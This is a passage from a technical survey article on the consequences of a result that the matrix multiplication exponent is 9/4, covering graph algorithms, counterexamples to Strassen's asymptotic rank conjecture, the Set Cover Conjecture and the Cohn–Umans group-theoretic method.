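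Cohn and Umans's 2003 list of equivalent problems also includes solving systems of linear equations. Solving AX = B for n right-hand sides is as hard as inversion, because setting B = I gives the inverse. For a single right-hand side, the solution has only n entries, and the reductions above give only the upper bound.

### Graph algorithms

Less is known about graph problems. In the 1970s, Alon Itai and Michael Rodeh noticed that matrix multiplication can find triangles, meaning three vertices that are all connected to each other. If A is the matrix with a 1 for each pair of connected vertices, the diagonal entries of A³ add up to six times the number of triangles. On a graph with n vertices, this method now takes about n^(9/4) steps (Alman, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Finding Hypercliques Faster Than Brute Force*).

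An algorithm can find the triangles in a sparse graph with m edges faster by treating vertices of low and high degree separately. A vertex is low if it has at most D neighbours, and high otherwise. To find all triangles with a low vertex, the algorithm goes through the edges at low vertices and tries the other neighbours of the low endpoint, which takes about mD steps. There are at most 2m/D high vertices, so matrix multiplication finds the triangles among them in about (m/D)^ω steps. The two step counts are equal when D = m^((ω−1)/(ω+1)), and the total is then about m^(2ω/(ω+1)). For ω = 9/4 this is m^(18/13), whereas ω = 2 would have given m^(4/3). With a billion edges, the difference is a factor of about 2.9, ignoring constants.

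Nešetřil and Poljak reduced finding k-cliques, which are groups of k mutually connected vertices, to finding triangles. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026) also uses their construction for graphs with weights. If k is divisible by 3, the new graph has one vertex for each clique of size k/3, and two vertices are connected if their cliques together form a clique of size 2k/3. Triangles in the new graph correspond to k-cliques in the old one. Since the new graph has up to n^(k/3) vertices, the search takes about n^(ωk/3) = n^(3k/4) steps, whereas ω = 2 would have given n^(2k/3). For k = 6 this is n^4.5, compared with n⁴ if ω were 2 and n⁶ for brute force. According to *The 3-Uniform Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026), this method was still the fastest known algorithm in November 2026.

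These running times are upper bounds, and the theorem doesn't prevent other algorithms from beating them. It does give a lower bound for the algebraic version of triangle counting, which is to compute the polynomial

Σ xᵢⱼ yⱼₖ zₖᵢ,

summed over all i, j and k. Its partial derivative with respect to zₖᵢ is the entry of XY in row i and column k. By the theorem of Baur and Strassen, any arithmetic circuit for this one polynomial therefore needs about n^(9/4) operations. An algorithm that detects triangles has an easier task, since it only has to answer yes or no, and only for zeros and ones.

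Nogler and colleagues argue that several other graph problems probably need about n^ω steps. They rely partly on the Triangle Detection Hypothesis, which states that detecting a triangle takes n^(ω−o(1)) time on an ordinary computer. If ω were 2, this would be trivially true, because just reading a dense graph takes about n² steps. With ω above 2, it is a substantial conjecture that could be false. It is supported partly by the fact that if either triangle detection or Boolean matrix multiplication has an algorithm that beats n³ by a power of n, so does the other. But this equivalence doesn't preserve the exact exponent. An n² algorithm for triangle detection would give only an n^(8/3) algorithm for Boolean matrix multiplication, which is slower than the one we have.

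Several core conjectures of this kind, about running times, were refuted within a few weeks in October 2026. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) reasonably concludes that this makes lower bounds without hypotheses more important. In November, Alman and colleagues refuted another conjecture, about hypercliques, which generalise triangles to graphs whose edges join three or more vertices. For example, four vertices form a hyperclique if all four triples among them are edges. One reason to believe that no algorithm is faster than checking all n⁴ possibilities was that the corresponding tensor, which has four legs, has rank n⁴. Using an argument that ChatGPT 6 Pro found, Alman and colleagues constructed arithmetic circuits that are smaller by a power of n.

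Could the lower bound for matrix multiplication fail in the same way? It can't, because matrix multiplication has only three legs. With four legs, rank can greatly exceed the number of multiplications. Alman and colleagues give the example

(x₁z₁ + … + xₙzₙ)(y₁w₁ + … + yₙwₙ),

which has rank n² although 2n + 1 multiplications compute it. A circuit can first build two complicated expressions and then multiply them, while rank allows only products of linear ones. With three legs, this freedom gains at most the factor of two from the previous section.

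An algorithm that doesn't use fast matrix multiplication can also improve on an upper bound written in terms of ω. In *Sparse Matrix Multiplication Exponent 1.5 in the Low-bandwidth Model*, Gupta, Suomela and Vahidi (2026) consider n computers that each send and receive one short message per round. Together they multiply two matrices with at most d nonzero entries in each row and column, and they need only a similarly sparse part of the product. The computers know the positions of these entries in advance. The best earlier algorithm over fields took about d^1.832 rounds, and the latest value of ω would have lowered this only to d^1.822. The new algorithm, designed mainly by GPT-6, takes d^1.5 rounds whatever the value of ω. Wherever many requested entries lie in the same d rows and d columns, it groups them into a cluster and assigns √d computers to it. There may be many remaining entries,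 but they are spread thinly enough for the computers to handle them directly.

### Theorems that begin "if ω = 2"

A theorem of the form "if ω = 2, then P" is still true, but it no longer gives any reason to believe P. Something similar happened in October to lower bounds based on 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams found an algorithm faster than the 3SUM hypothesis allowed, and *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems* (2026) says that this made a large body of results "vacuous". The note rederived many of them from a hypothesis about arithmetic progressions, but Alman and colleagues refuted that hypothesis in November, along with the hyperclique hypothesis.

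Theorems that assume ω = 2 are usually easier to repair, because their proofs tend to use ω only in a running time, where one can substitute 9/4 for 2. The table gives exponents of n, except in the first row, which gives the exponent of m.

| Problem | Formula | Before October 2026 | Now | If ω were 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle in a graph with m edges | 2ω/(ω+1) | 1.407 | 1.385 | 1.333 |
| Clique of size 6 | 2ω | 4.742 | 4.5 | 4 |
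| All-pairs bottleneck paths | (3+ω)/2 | 2.686 | 2.625 | 2.5 |
| Dense product on n linked computers, in rounds | 1 − 2/ω | 0.157 | 0.111 | 0 |
| Simplicial vertex under deletions | rectangular | 2.5275 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Bottleneck paths are routes whose narrowest link is as wide as possible. Nogler and colleagues list about ten other problems with the same formula for running time, including RNA folding. If ω were 2, all of them would take n^2.5 steps, which looks like a natural limit. At n^2.625, it is less clear whether the extra 1/8 in the exponent comes from the problem or the algorithm. In the fourth row, each computer can exchange about n numbers per round, and ω = 2 would have made the number of rounds grow more slowly than any power of n.

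The problem in the last row is to delete vertices from a graph one at a time and to report, whenever asked, a vertex whose neighbours are all connected to each other. Nogler and colleagues solve it in about (n/Δ) · MM(n,Δ,n) + mΔ steps, where MM(n,Δ,n) is the time to multiply an n × Δ matrix by a Δ × n matrix and Δ can be chosen freely. In a dense graph, m is about n². With Δ = √n, the matrix product takes about n² steps by the new rectangular bounds, so both terms are about n^2.5. Even ω = 2 would not have given a better bound, because the algorithm only multiplies matrices thin enough to have exponent 2. Shortest paths in unweighted directed graphs had the same record of n^2.5275, and the rectangular bounds lower it to n^2.5 as well.

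## Strassen's asymptotic rank conjecture after the proof

The conjecture ω = 2 was the best-known case of a more general conjecture that Strassen published in 1994. Asymptotic rank is the growth rate per factor of the rank of a tensor's high powers, and Strassen's conjecture would have made it easy to compute. The general conjecture is also false, and it fails for other tensors as well as for matrix multiplication.

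A tensor's flattening ranks are the ranks of the three matrices formed by merging two of its legs. They are spectral points, so the largest of them is a lower bound on the asymptotic rank. Strassen conjectured that the two are equal for tensors with a certain structure.

### Concise and tight tensors

A d × d × d tensor is concise if all three flattening ranks are d. This excludes only tensors written with more variables than they need. For example, the tensor of the two numbers (x₁ + x₂)y₁ and (x₁ + x₂)y₂ is not concise, because a single variable could replace x₁ + x₂.

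A tensor is tight if, in suitable bases, one can label the positions on each leg with distinct integers so that the three labels of every nonzero cell add up to zero. Polynomial multiplication is tight: label the coefficient of tⁱ in the first polynomial i, the coefficient of tʲ in the second j, and the coefficient of tᵏ in the product −k. For 2 × 2 matrices, let the indices i, j and k be 0 or 1, and use the labels

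i − 2j for aᵢⱼ, 2j − 3k for bⱼₖ, and 3k − i for the output in row i and column k.

They add up to zero, and no two positions on the same leg have the same label. For instance, the four entries of the first matrix have the labels 0, −2, 1 and −1.

For d ≥ 5, almost no d × d × d tensor is tight. In a tight tensor, two labels determine the third, so at most d² of the d³ cells can be nonzero. Changing the bases adds at most 3d² parameters, for a total of at most 4d², which is less than d³. *Towards a Geometric Approach to Strassen's Asymptotic Rank Conjecture* (2018) explains that Strassen introduced the class because its combinatorial properties suit the laser method.

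The original conjecture was that every concise and tight d × d × d tensor has asymptotic rank d. A standard 1997 textbook raises the question of whether tightness is needed. In *A universal sequence of tensors for the asymptotic rank conjecture*, Kaski and Michałek (2024) call the version for all concise tensors the extended conjecture. In *The asymptotic spectrum of tensors is connected*, Vrana and Zuiddam (2026) use the most general form, which also covers tensors with sides of different lengths. In this form, the conjecture is that the asymptotic rank of any complex tensor equals its largest flattening rank.

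The general form does hold for many tensors. The polynomial multiplication tensor P(a,b) has border rank at most a + b − 1, and Doğan and colleagues note that its third flattening rank is also a + b − 1, so its asymptotic rank is the same. But in such cases the border rank of a single copy already equals the largest flattening rank, so taking high powers gives no further saving. The conjecture was bold for tensors such as ⟨2,2,2⟩, whose border rank is 7 but whose flattening ranks are all 4.

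### Two small counterexamples

The conjecture implies ω = 2 in two steps:

1. ⟨2,2,2⟩ is a concise and tight 4 × 4 × 4 tensor, so its asymptotic rank would be 4.
2. ω is the base-2 logarithm of this asymptotic rank, so ω would be log₂ 4 = 2.

Since ω = 9/4, the asymptotic rank of ⟨2,2,2⟩ is 2^(9/4) ≈ 4.757, while the conjecture predicts 4. The gap grows with matrix size: the tensor ⟨n,n,n⟩ has side d = n² and asymptotic rank n^(9/4) = d^(9/8), which for n = 1000 is 5.6 times the predicted d. The extended conjecture also fails, as does any version for a class of tensors between tight and concise.

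There is an even smaller counterexample, the Coppersmith–Winograd tensor cw₂. It encodes the three numbers

x₁y₂ + x₂y₁, x₀y₂ + x₂y₀ and x₀y₁ + x₁y₀,

which are the components of a cross product with plus signs in place of the minus signs. (This is the form over the complex numbers after a change of variables.) If we number each output by the index missing from it, the nonzero cells of the 3 × 3 × 3 array are the six whose coordinates are all different. Labelling the indices −1, 0 and 1 shows that cw₂ is tight.

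Computing the three numbers term by term takes six multiplications, but four are enough. The four products are (x₀ ± x₁ ± x₂)(y₀ ± y₁ ± y₂), one for each choice of signs, with the same signs in both brackets. Each output is a quarter of a sum of these products with suitable signs. This method gives 4ⁿ multiplications for the nth power of cw₂, while the rank conjecture predicts that 3^(n+o(n)) are enough.

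Coppersmith and Winograd's method turns such a saving into a bound on ω. They studied a family cw_q with side q + 1 and border rank q + 2, and if cw_q has asymptotic rank R, then

ω ≤ log_q(4R³/27).

This bound comes from treating the index 0 separately from the other q. Every nonzero cell then uses index 0 on exactly one leg. This is the pattern of the 2 × 2 × 2 tensor W, which has three nonzero cells, and in cw_q each of these cells holds an inner product of length q. Strassen determined how many independent multiplications high powers of W contain. Vrana and Zuiddam give the number as 3 · 2^(−2/3) ≈ 1.89 per factor, or 27/4 for every three factors. The 3N-th power of cw_q therefore contains about (27/4)^N products of two q^N × q^N matrices, with no variables in common between the products. By Schönhage's inequality, (27/4)^N · q^(ωN) ≤ R^(3N), which is the bound above.

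For q = 8, setting R to the border rank, 10, gives ω ≤ 2.404. For q = 2, R = 3 would give ω ≤ log₂ 4 = 2, so for decades cw₂ was a candidate for proving that ω = 2. The inequality now gives a lower bound on R instead. Inserting ω = 9/4 yields R³ ≥ (27/4) · 2^(9/4) ≈ 32.11, so R is at least about 3.178. This bound comes from combining the 1990 inequality with the November theorem, not from a direct analysis of cw₂, and the true value of R may be anywhere from there up to 4.

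The same calculation gives R ≥ 1.89 · q^(3/4) for the other members of the family:

| q | Conjectured asymptotic rank | Lower bound from ω = 9/4 | Border rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3.178 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 4.308 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 6.319 | 7 |
| 7 | 8 | 8.133 | 9 |
| 8 | 9 | 8.990 | 10 |

From q = 8 on, the lower bound is below the conjectured value, so for these tensors the conjecture may still be right.

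### Almost every tensor is a counterexample

The conjecture has a counterexample for every d ≥ 3, so its failure is not limited to a few unusual tensors. The direct sum of cw₂ and d − 3 scalar multiplications is a concise and tight d × d × d tensor. Each multiplication adds exactly 1 to the asymptotic rank, because every spectral point is additive, so the asymptotic rank of the sum is at least d + 0.178. For d = 2 there is no counterexample, because every concise 2 × 2 × 2 tensor over the complex numbers has border rank 2.

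For d ≥ 3 the extended conjecture fails almost everywhere. Christandl and colleagues proved in *Asymptotic tensor rank is characterized by polynomials* that, for every number r, the complex tensors of a given size with asymptotic rank at most r are the common zeros of finitely many polynomials. If r is below the asymptotic rank of cw₂, at least one of these polynomials is nonzero at cw₂ and therefore vanishes only on a set of measure zero. Hence almost every 3 × 3 × 3 tensor has asymptotic rank at least that of cw₂, which is at least 3.178. By the same argument, almost every 4 × 4 × 4 tensor has asymptotic rank at least 4.757.

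A bound with a larger exponent could replace the conjecture. As Kaski and Michałek point out, Strassen bounded the asymptotic rank of all d × d × d tensors from above in terms of the exponent of matrix multiplication. That bound is now d^(3/2), while the matrix multiplication tensor has asymptotic rank d^(9/8). The largest exponent for any such tensor is therefore between 1.125 and 1.5, rather than 1 as the conjecture claimed.

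The most optimistic conjecture still possible is that no tensor is worse than matrix multiplication, so d^(9/8) is always enough. There is little reason to believe this except that no worse example is known. It is false if the asymptotic rank of cw₂ is above 3^(9/8) ≈ 3.44, which the known bounds allow. Kaski and Michałek's main result is useful here because it does not depend on the conjecture being true. They construct an explicit sequence of tensors that determines the worst exponent for each d, so one can look for the true value without considering all tensors.

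### The missing spectral points

By Strassen's duality, some spectral point has the value 2^(9/4) at ⟨2,2,2⟩, but nobody has a formula for such a point. The explicitly known spectral points include Strassen's support functionals and the quantum functionals of Christandl, Vrana and Zuiddam, and both families contain the three flattening ranks. Sakabe, Doğan and Walter proved in 2026 that the quantum functionals coincide with the upper support functionals, and Li describes these as the only spectral points known explicitly.

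An upper support functional measures how evenly one can spread probability over a tensor:

1. Assign probabilities to the nonzero cells, and compute the resulting distribution of positions on each leg.
2. Take a weighted average of the entropies of the three distributions, in bits, with fixed weights that add up to 1.
3. Choose the probabilities that make this average as large as possible, and then the bases that make the result as small as possible. The functional is 2 to the power of this number.

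For ⟨2,2,2⟩, equal probabilities on the eight nonzero cells make all four positions on each leg equally likely. Each entropy is then 2 bits, the maximum for four positions, so the functional has the value 2² = 4. No other choice of bases can lower this value, because the Nth tensor power of ⟨2,2,2⟩ contains 4^(N−o(N)) independent multiplications, which forces every spectral point to be at least 4 on ⟨2,2,2⟩.

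These functionals never exceed d on any d × d × d tensor, whatever the weights, because a leg with d positions has entropy at most log₂ d. Vrana and Zuiddam noted at the beginning of November that if the known constructions gave all spectral points, ω would be 2 and the rank conjecture would be true. The lower bound of 24 November therefore proves that other spectral points exist. By the argument for cw_q, a spectral point that reaches 2^(9/4) at ⟨2,2,2⟩ is also at least 3.178 at cw₂, so it exceeds the side lengths of both tensors, which are 4 and 3.

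Infinitely many points must also be missing. Strassen proved in 1988 that the values of all spectral points at ⟨2,2,2⟩ fill the interval from 4 to 2^ω. The upper end is now known to be 4.757, and the known points are all at the lower end. Vrana and Zuiddam proved a similar result for every complex tensor by showing that a continuous path of spectral points connects any spectral point to each flattening rank. They hoped this would give a new way to prove upper bounds on ω below 9/4. The theorem ruled out such bounds three weeks later, but the approach can still be used to bound the asymptotic ranks of other tensors.

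Strassen's interval also determines exactly when one collection of square matrix products can be converted into another in high tensor powers. For every σ between 2 and ω, the sum of n^σ over the matrix sizes n must be at least as large for the starting collection as for the target. Five 2 × 2 products are enough to make one 4 × 4 product, because 5 · 2^σ ≥ 4^σ up to σ = 9/4, but four are not. In the other direction, a 4 × 4 product yields only four 2 × 2 products. If ω were 2, four 2 × 2 products and one 4 × 4 product could each be converted into the other.

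### The Set Cover Conjecture

The rank conjecture also had consequences for problems unrelated to matrices. Set Cover is the problem of covering n elements with as few sets as possible from a given family. The best general algorithms take about 2^n steps, times a polynomial in the number of sets. The Set Cover Conjecture states that for every ε > 0 there is a k such that no algorithm achieves (2 − ε)^n for sets of at most k elements, so 2 would be the best possible base even when all sets are small.

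Björklund and Kaski (2023), in *The Asymptotic Rank Conjecture and the Set Cover Conjecture are not Both True*, proved that the rank conjecture would refute this. Kevin Pratt soon found a simpler and stronger argument, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Given a cover, assign each element to one of the sets that contain it. Since the sets are small, one can divide them into three groups that are each responsible for about n/3 elements.
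2. Make a list of all collections of about n/3 elements that a given number of sets can cover. There are about 1.89^n collections of this size, and making the list takes about as many steps.
3. Look for three collections on the list that have no element in common and together contain everything.

Step 3 amounts to evaluating a tensor whose nonzero cells correspond to the ways of dividing n elements into three equal parts. Each side of the tensor has length about 1.89^n. If its rank were barely larger than its side length, as the rank conjecture implies, the algorithm would take about 1.89^n steps, fewer than 2^n.

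With only three elements, each part is a single element and the three parts must all be different, so the tensor is cw₂. The rank conjecture is therefore false for the smallest tensor in the family that the argument uses. The theorem that the two conjectures cannot both be true still holds, but it no longer gives any reason to doubt the Set Cover Conjecture.

The argument does not need the full rank conjecture, however. It gives an algorithm faster than 2^n if the large tensors in this family have asymptotic rank below d^1.089, where d is the side length, since 1.89^1.089 ≈ 2. The value of ω does not rule that out. But a proof of such a bound would have to use something special about these tensors, because even the optimistic bound of d^(9/8) for all tensors would give an algorithm that takes about 2.05^n steps, which is slower than 2^n. If ω had been below about 2.178, assuming that matrix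 multiplication is the worst case would have been enough to refute the Set Cover Conjecture.

Other conditional algorithms are in the same position. In 2025 Björklund and four colleagues used the rank conjecture to compute the chromatic number of an n-vertex graph in slightly fewer than 2^n steps. The chromatic number is the least number of colours needed to give neighbouring vertices different colours. Their method still gives correct answers, but it is no longer guaranteed to take fewer than 2^n steps, because it relied on low-rank decompositions whose existence followed only from the conjecture.

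### Set Cover after the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Set Cover Conjecture lost a different kind of support in October 2026. It resembles the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns k-SAT, the problem of satisfying a logical formula whose clauses each contain at most k variables. According to that hypothesis, the base 2 in the running time 2^n is the best possible as k grows. The weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis states only that 3-SAT takes exponential time. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted both with algorithms that, for every fixed k, take

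2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

steps on n variables, as Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, report.

This does not refute the Set Cover Conjecture. As of August 2026, nobody could derive that conjecture from SETH or SETH from it, according to *Link the Set Cover Conjecture to SETH*, an entry in an online list of open problems. The obvious way to use the new algorithms, writing Set Cover as a formula that specifies which set covers each element, also fails. With up to about n^k sets, each choice takes about k log₂ n bits, so the formula has on the order of n log n variables. The new running time then has an exponent of about n √log n, which is worse than n. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes the same obstacle for several graph problems whose solutions must be connected.

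Some instances have become easier, though. If there are m sets of bounded size, a formula of length proportional to m can express the problem, with one variable per set to indicate whether it is in the cover. Brunner and colleagues note that the new algorithms handle formulas of length L in 2^(O(L/√log L)) steps. If m is at most a constant times n, this grows more slowly than any fixed exponential in n, so only families with many more sets than elements can still be as hard as the Set Cover Conjecture requires. The main evidence that those are hard is that nobody has found a faster algorithm, which was also true of k-SAT until October.

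## How groups are used to multiply matrices

Strassen's rank conjecture came from studying tensors in general, while a second programme aimed at ω = 2 came from group theory. In *A group-theoretic approach to fast matrix multiplication* (2003), Henry Cohn and Chris Umans proposed embedding a matrix product in a larger multiplication based on a finite group, because Fourier analysis breaks the larger multiplication into small pieces. The programme never set a record bound on ω, but it reproduced Coppersmith and Winograd's bound with different tools.

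### The group algebra

The group algebra of a finite group G consists of formal sums of group elements with number coefficients, such as 3g + 5h. Multiplying two such sums means expanding the brackets and combining the group elements using the group operation. Each sum has |G| coefficients, where |G| is the number of elements in G, so multiplying term by term takes |G|² multiplications.

Take the group with two elements, 1 and g, where g² = 1. Then

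(a + bg)(c + dg) = (ac + bd) + (ad + bc)g.

Two multiplications are enough, instead of four: p = (a + b)(c + d) and r = (a − b)(c − d). The two coefficients are (p + r)/2 and (p − r)/2.

This is the smallest case of the discrete Fourier transform. In the cyclic group of order m, whose elements are the powers of some g with g^m = 1, an element of the group algebra is a polynomial in g whose exponents wrap around at m. The transform evaluates this polynomial at the m complex solutions of x^m = 1, which is the evaluation step of interpolation, so multiplication in the group algebra becomes m separate multiplications of numbers. If m is at least 2n − 1, the product of two polynomials of length n does not wrap around, so one can read off its coefficients. The fast Fourier transform computes the transform in about m log m operations. That speed doesn't matter here, because the transform is linear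 and so doesn't affect the exponent, just as the 18 additions in Strassen's method don't.

Every finite abelian group works the same way. In a non-abelian group, gh and hg can differ, and separate multiplications of numbers cannot reproduce this. Matrices can. For every finite group, a linear change of coordinates turns multiplication in the complex group algebra into separate products of square matrices, or blocks, of sizes d₁, d₂, and so on. Counting coordinates gives

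d₁² + d₂² + … = |G|.

For the group of six permutations of three objects, the sizes are 1, 1 and 2, and their squares sum to 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. For an abelian group, all the sizes are 1.

### The triple product property

To embed a matrix product AB in the group algebra, choose three subsets S, T and U of G. Label the rows of A with the elements of S, its columns and the rows of B with those of T, and the columns of B with those of U. Then multiply the two sums

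Σ A_{st} s⁻¹t and Σ B_{tu} t⁻¹u.

A term from the first sum and a term from the second give the group element s⁻¹t · t′⁻¹u. If t = t′, the middle cancels and leaves s⁻¹u. All the terms of the entry of AB in row s and column u therefore end up in the coefficient of s⁻¹u. The danger is that unwanted terms end up there too. The triple product property excludes this. It requires that, for all s and s′ in S, t and t′ in T, and u and u′ in U,

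s′s⁻¹ · tt′⁻¹ · uu′⁻¹ = 1 only if s = s′, t = t′ and u = u′.

If it holds, the coefficient of s⁻¹u is the (s, u) entry of AB. *Limits on All Known (and Some Unknown) Approaches to Matrix Multiplication* describes this in terms of tensors, as setting the variables of all unused group elements to zero in the tensor of the group algebra. This leaves ⟨|S|,|T|,|U|⟩, which is therefore a restriction of the direct sum of the block products ⟨dᵢ,dᵢ,dᵢ⟩.

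The smallest non-abelian example uses the permutations of three objects. Let each of S, T and U contain the identity and a different one of the three swaps. These sets are subgroups, so the condition says that a product of one element from each is the identity only if all three are. It holds because a product of one swap, two different swaps or three swaps is never the identity. The group algebra, which has dimension 6, therefore contains a 2 × 2 matrix product. But one of its blocks is also a 2 × 2 matrix product, so the embedding replaces one such product with another plus two extra multiplications.

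The general trade-off follows from counting multiplications on both sides. The block of size dᵢ takes about dᵢ^ω multiplications, and a matrix product of shape |S| × |T| × |U| needs at least (|S||T||U|)^(ω/3). Hence

(|S||T||U|)^(ω/3) ≤ d₁^ω + d₂^ω + …

The word "about" stands for a constant C and a small ε, since we know only that a block takes at most C·dᵢ^(ω+ε) multiplications. Tensor powers remove the constant. The block sizes in the ℓth power are all the products of ℓ of the dᵢ, so together the blocks take at most C·(Σ dᵢ^(ω+ε))^ℓ multiplications. Taking the ℓth root and letting ℓ grow eliminates C, and then ε can go to zero.

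### What a proof of exponent two would have needed

The triple product property makes all the products s⁻¹t different, so |S||T| ≤ |G|, and the same holds for the other two pairs. Together, these bounds give |S||T||U| ≤ |G|^(3/2). On the right side of the inequality, the sum of the dᵢ^ω is at least the sum of the dᵢ², which is |G|. So a proof of ω = 2 needed groups in which the three sets have, on average, close to |G|^(1/2) elements.

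With an abelian group, the method is no better than the schoolbook rule. Because the factors commute, the triple product property forces all products stu to be different, so |S||T||U| is at most |G|. An n × n product therefore needs a group with at least n³ elements.

Large sets are not enough, because the blocks must also be small. If the largest block has size d, the right side is at most d^(ω−2)·|G|. Write |G|^(1/α) for the geometric mean of the three set sizes and |G|^(1/γ) for the largest block. If α < γ, the inequality becomes

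ω ≤ α(γ − 2)/(γ − α).

Both α and γ are always greater than 2. For γ = 4 and α = 2.1, the bound on ω is about 2.21, and it tends to 2 if α tends to 2 while γ stays at 4. In general, proving ω = 2 this way requires α to approach 2 faster than γ does, which Cohn and Umans describe as a race between the two.

In 2003 they had several groups with good sets and bad blocks:

- Arrange n(n + 1)/2 points in a triangle with n points on each side, and take all permutations of the points. For each side of the triangle, take the subgroup that moves points only along lines parallel to that side. These three subgroups have the triple product property, and α tends to 2 as n grows. But the largest block is larger than the subgroups. The case n = 2 is the example with three swaps.
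- The 2 × 2 matrices of determinant 1 over a field with q elements form a group of order q³ − q, which contains three suitable subgroups of size q. The largest block has size q + 1.
- A computer search found a group of order 80 with sets of sizes 5, 5 and 8. The schoolbook rule takes 200 multiplications for a matrix product of this shape. The group has five blocks of size 1 and three of size 5, and multiplying those by the schoolbook rule takes 5 + 3·125 = 380.

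The inequality gives a bound below 3 only if |S||T||U| is greater than the sum of the dᵢ³. Cohn and Umans did not know whether any group meets this condition, and thought a theorem of representation theory might rule it out.

### The first group that worked

Two years later, with Robert Kleinberg and Balázs Szegedy, they found one. The construction in *Group-theoretic algorithms for matrix multiplication* starts with the group H = (Z_n)³, whose elements are triples of numbers added modulo n. The group G contains all pairs (a, b) of elements of H, together with a swap τ that exchanges the two copies of H, so τ(a, b)τ = (b, a). G has order n³ · n³ · 2 = 2n⁶.

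Let H₁, H₂ and H₃ be the elements of H that are zero outside the first, second or third coordinate. Each of the three sets consists of elements (a, b) and (a, b)τ, where a and b satisfy the following conditions:

| Set | a is a nonzero element of | b is any element of |
|---|---|---|
| S₁ | H₁ | H₂ |
| S₂ | H₂ | H₃ |
| S₃ | H₃ | H₁ |

There are n − 1 choices for a, n for b, and two for the swap, so each set has 2n(n − 1) elements.

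To check the triple product property, take one quotient from each set and suppose their product is the identity. The identity contains no swap, so either none or two of the quotients contain one. If none does, the three quotients act on separate coordinates in each copy of H, so they cannot cancel and each must be the identity. Suppose instead that the quotients from S₁ and S₂ contain a swap. When the product is multiplied out, the only contribution to the first coordinate of the first copy of H is the entry a of an element of S₁. This entry is nonzero, so the product is not the identity. The other two cases are similar.

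The blocks are small because the pairs without a swap form an abelian subgroup containing half of G, and this limits every block to size 2. The sum of the dᵢ³ is therefore at most 2|G| = 4n⁶, while the product of the set sizes is 8n³(n − 1)³. From n = 5 on, the second number is larger. The inequality now says that (2n(n − 1))^ω ≤ 2^(ω−2) · 2n⁶, which simplifies to

ω ≤ (6 log n − log 2) / log(n(n − 1)).

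The right side tends to 3 as n grows, and for small n the condition that a is nonzero excludes too large a share of the elements from the sets. The best value is n = 17, which gives ω < 2.9088. The sets then have 544 elements, so the group can be used to multiply 544 × 544 matrices. The schoolbook rule takes 161 million multiplications. The group algebra method takes at most 97 million, even with the schoolbook rule for the 2 × 2 blocks.

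This is a much weaker bound than Strassen's 2.807. It mattered because it showed that the method works at all.

### Several products in one abelian group

The swap packs two unrelated matrix products into one. The same idea works without the swap in an abelian group and gives a better bound. Using an abelian group saves multiplications only when computing more than one matrix product at once.

Let M, N, P and Q be 15 × 15 matrices, and suppose we want MN and PQ. Take polynomials in three variables x, y and z whose exponents wrap around at 16, which is the group algebra of (Z₁₆)³. Multiply

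Σ M_{ij} x^(−i) y^j + Σ P_{ij} y^(−i) z^j

by

Σ N_{jk} y^(−j) z^k + Σ Q_{jk} z^(−j) x^k,

where all indices run from 1 to 15. The coefficient of x^(−i)z^k in the result is the entry of MN in row i and column k, and the coefficient of y^(−i)x^k is the entry of PQ. No other terms interfere:

- A term of M times a term of N with a different j leaves a power of y as well as powers of x and z. Mismatched terms of P and Q likewise contain all three variables, while every output contains just two.
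- A term of M times a term of Q contains both y and z, while every output lacks one of them.
- A term of P times a term of N contains no x, while every output contains x.

This takes 16³ = 4,096 multiplications using the Fourier transform, while the schoolbook rule takes 2 · 15³ = 6,750 for the two products. Schönhage's inequality gives 2 · 15^ω ≤ 4,096, so ω < 2.816.

The general condition is the simultaneous triple product property. It concerns several triples of sets Aᵢ, Bᵢ, Cᵢ in the same group. Each triple must have the triple product property, and, in additive notation,

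aᵢ − a′ⱼ + bⱼ − b′ₖ + cₖ − c′ᵢ = 0 only if i = j = k,

where each letter stands for any element of the corresponding set. The second condition keeps the products apart. In an abelian group H all blocks have size 1, so the sum of (|Aᵢ||Bᵢ||Cᵢ|)^(ω/3) over all triples is at most |H|.

This version is easier to work with but not more powerful. Given n triples in H, Cohn and colleagues form a larger group from n copies of H and all permutations of the copies, and show that it contains three sets with the ordinary property. The larger group gives the same bounds in the limit of high powers. All their successful constructions have this form, with an abelian group where the matrix products take place and a group of permutations that combines them.

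### Uniquely solvable puzzles

How many products fit into one abelian group? One can record the example above by writing, under each variable, whether it indexes the rows (1), the summation (2) or the columns (3) of a product:

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| MN | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| PQ | 3 | 1 | 2 |

A puzzle of width k is a set of words of length k over the symbols 1, 2 and 3. The positions of a word's 1s, 2s and 3s form its three pieces. The puzzle is uniquely solvable, or a USP, if reassembling the pieces into rows, with one piece of each kind per row and no overlaps, always gives back the original words. In the table, the row with a 1 under x still has columns y and z to fill. If its 2 went under z, a 3 would have to go under y, but no piece has a 3 there. So the 2 goes under y and the 3 under z, and the solution is unique.

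A strong USP satisfies the stricter condition that every wrong assembly has a cell where exactly two pieces overlap. The condition specifies exactly two because of how the triple product property is proved. In the proof, a wrong assembly corresponds to an equation in which three differences of group elements must add up to zero. Where exactly two pieces overlap, exactly one difference is nonzero, so nothing can cancel it and the equation fails. Where all three pieces overlap, all the differences are zero and there is no contradiction. In an empty cell, all three differences are nonzero and might cancel.

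The strong USP capacity is the largest C for which there are strong USPs with about C^k words of width k, for arbitrarily large k. To turn such a puzzle into an algorithm, take the group (Z_m)^k. For each word, let the three sets consist of the group elements that are nonzero exactly where the word has a 1, a 2 or a 3. The volume of the corresponding matrix product is (m − 1)^k, because each position contributes m − 1 choices to one of the sets. The simultaneous inequality becomes C^k · (m − 1)^(kω/3) ≤ m^k, or

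ω ≤ 3(log m − log C) / log(m − 1).

This derivation requires puzzles that satisfy a condition on every three words, which is stricter than the definition of a strong USP. But the 2005 paper proves that these "local" puzzles have the same capacity as strong USPs.

### From 2.67 to 2.48

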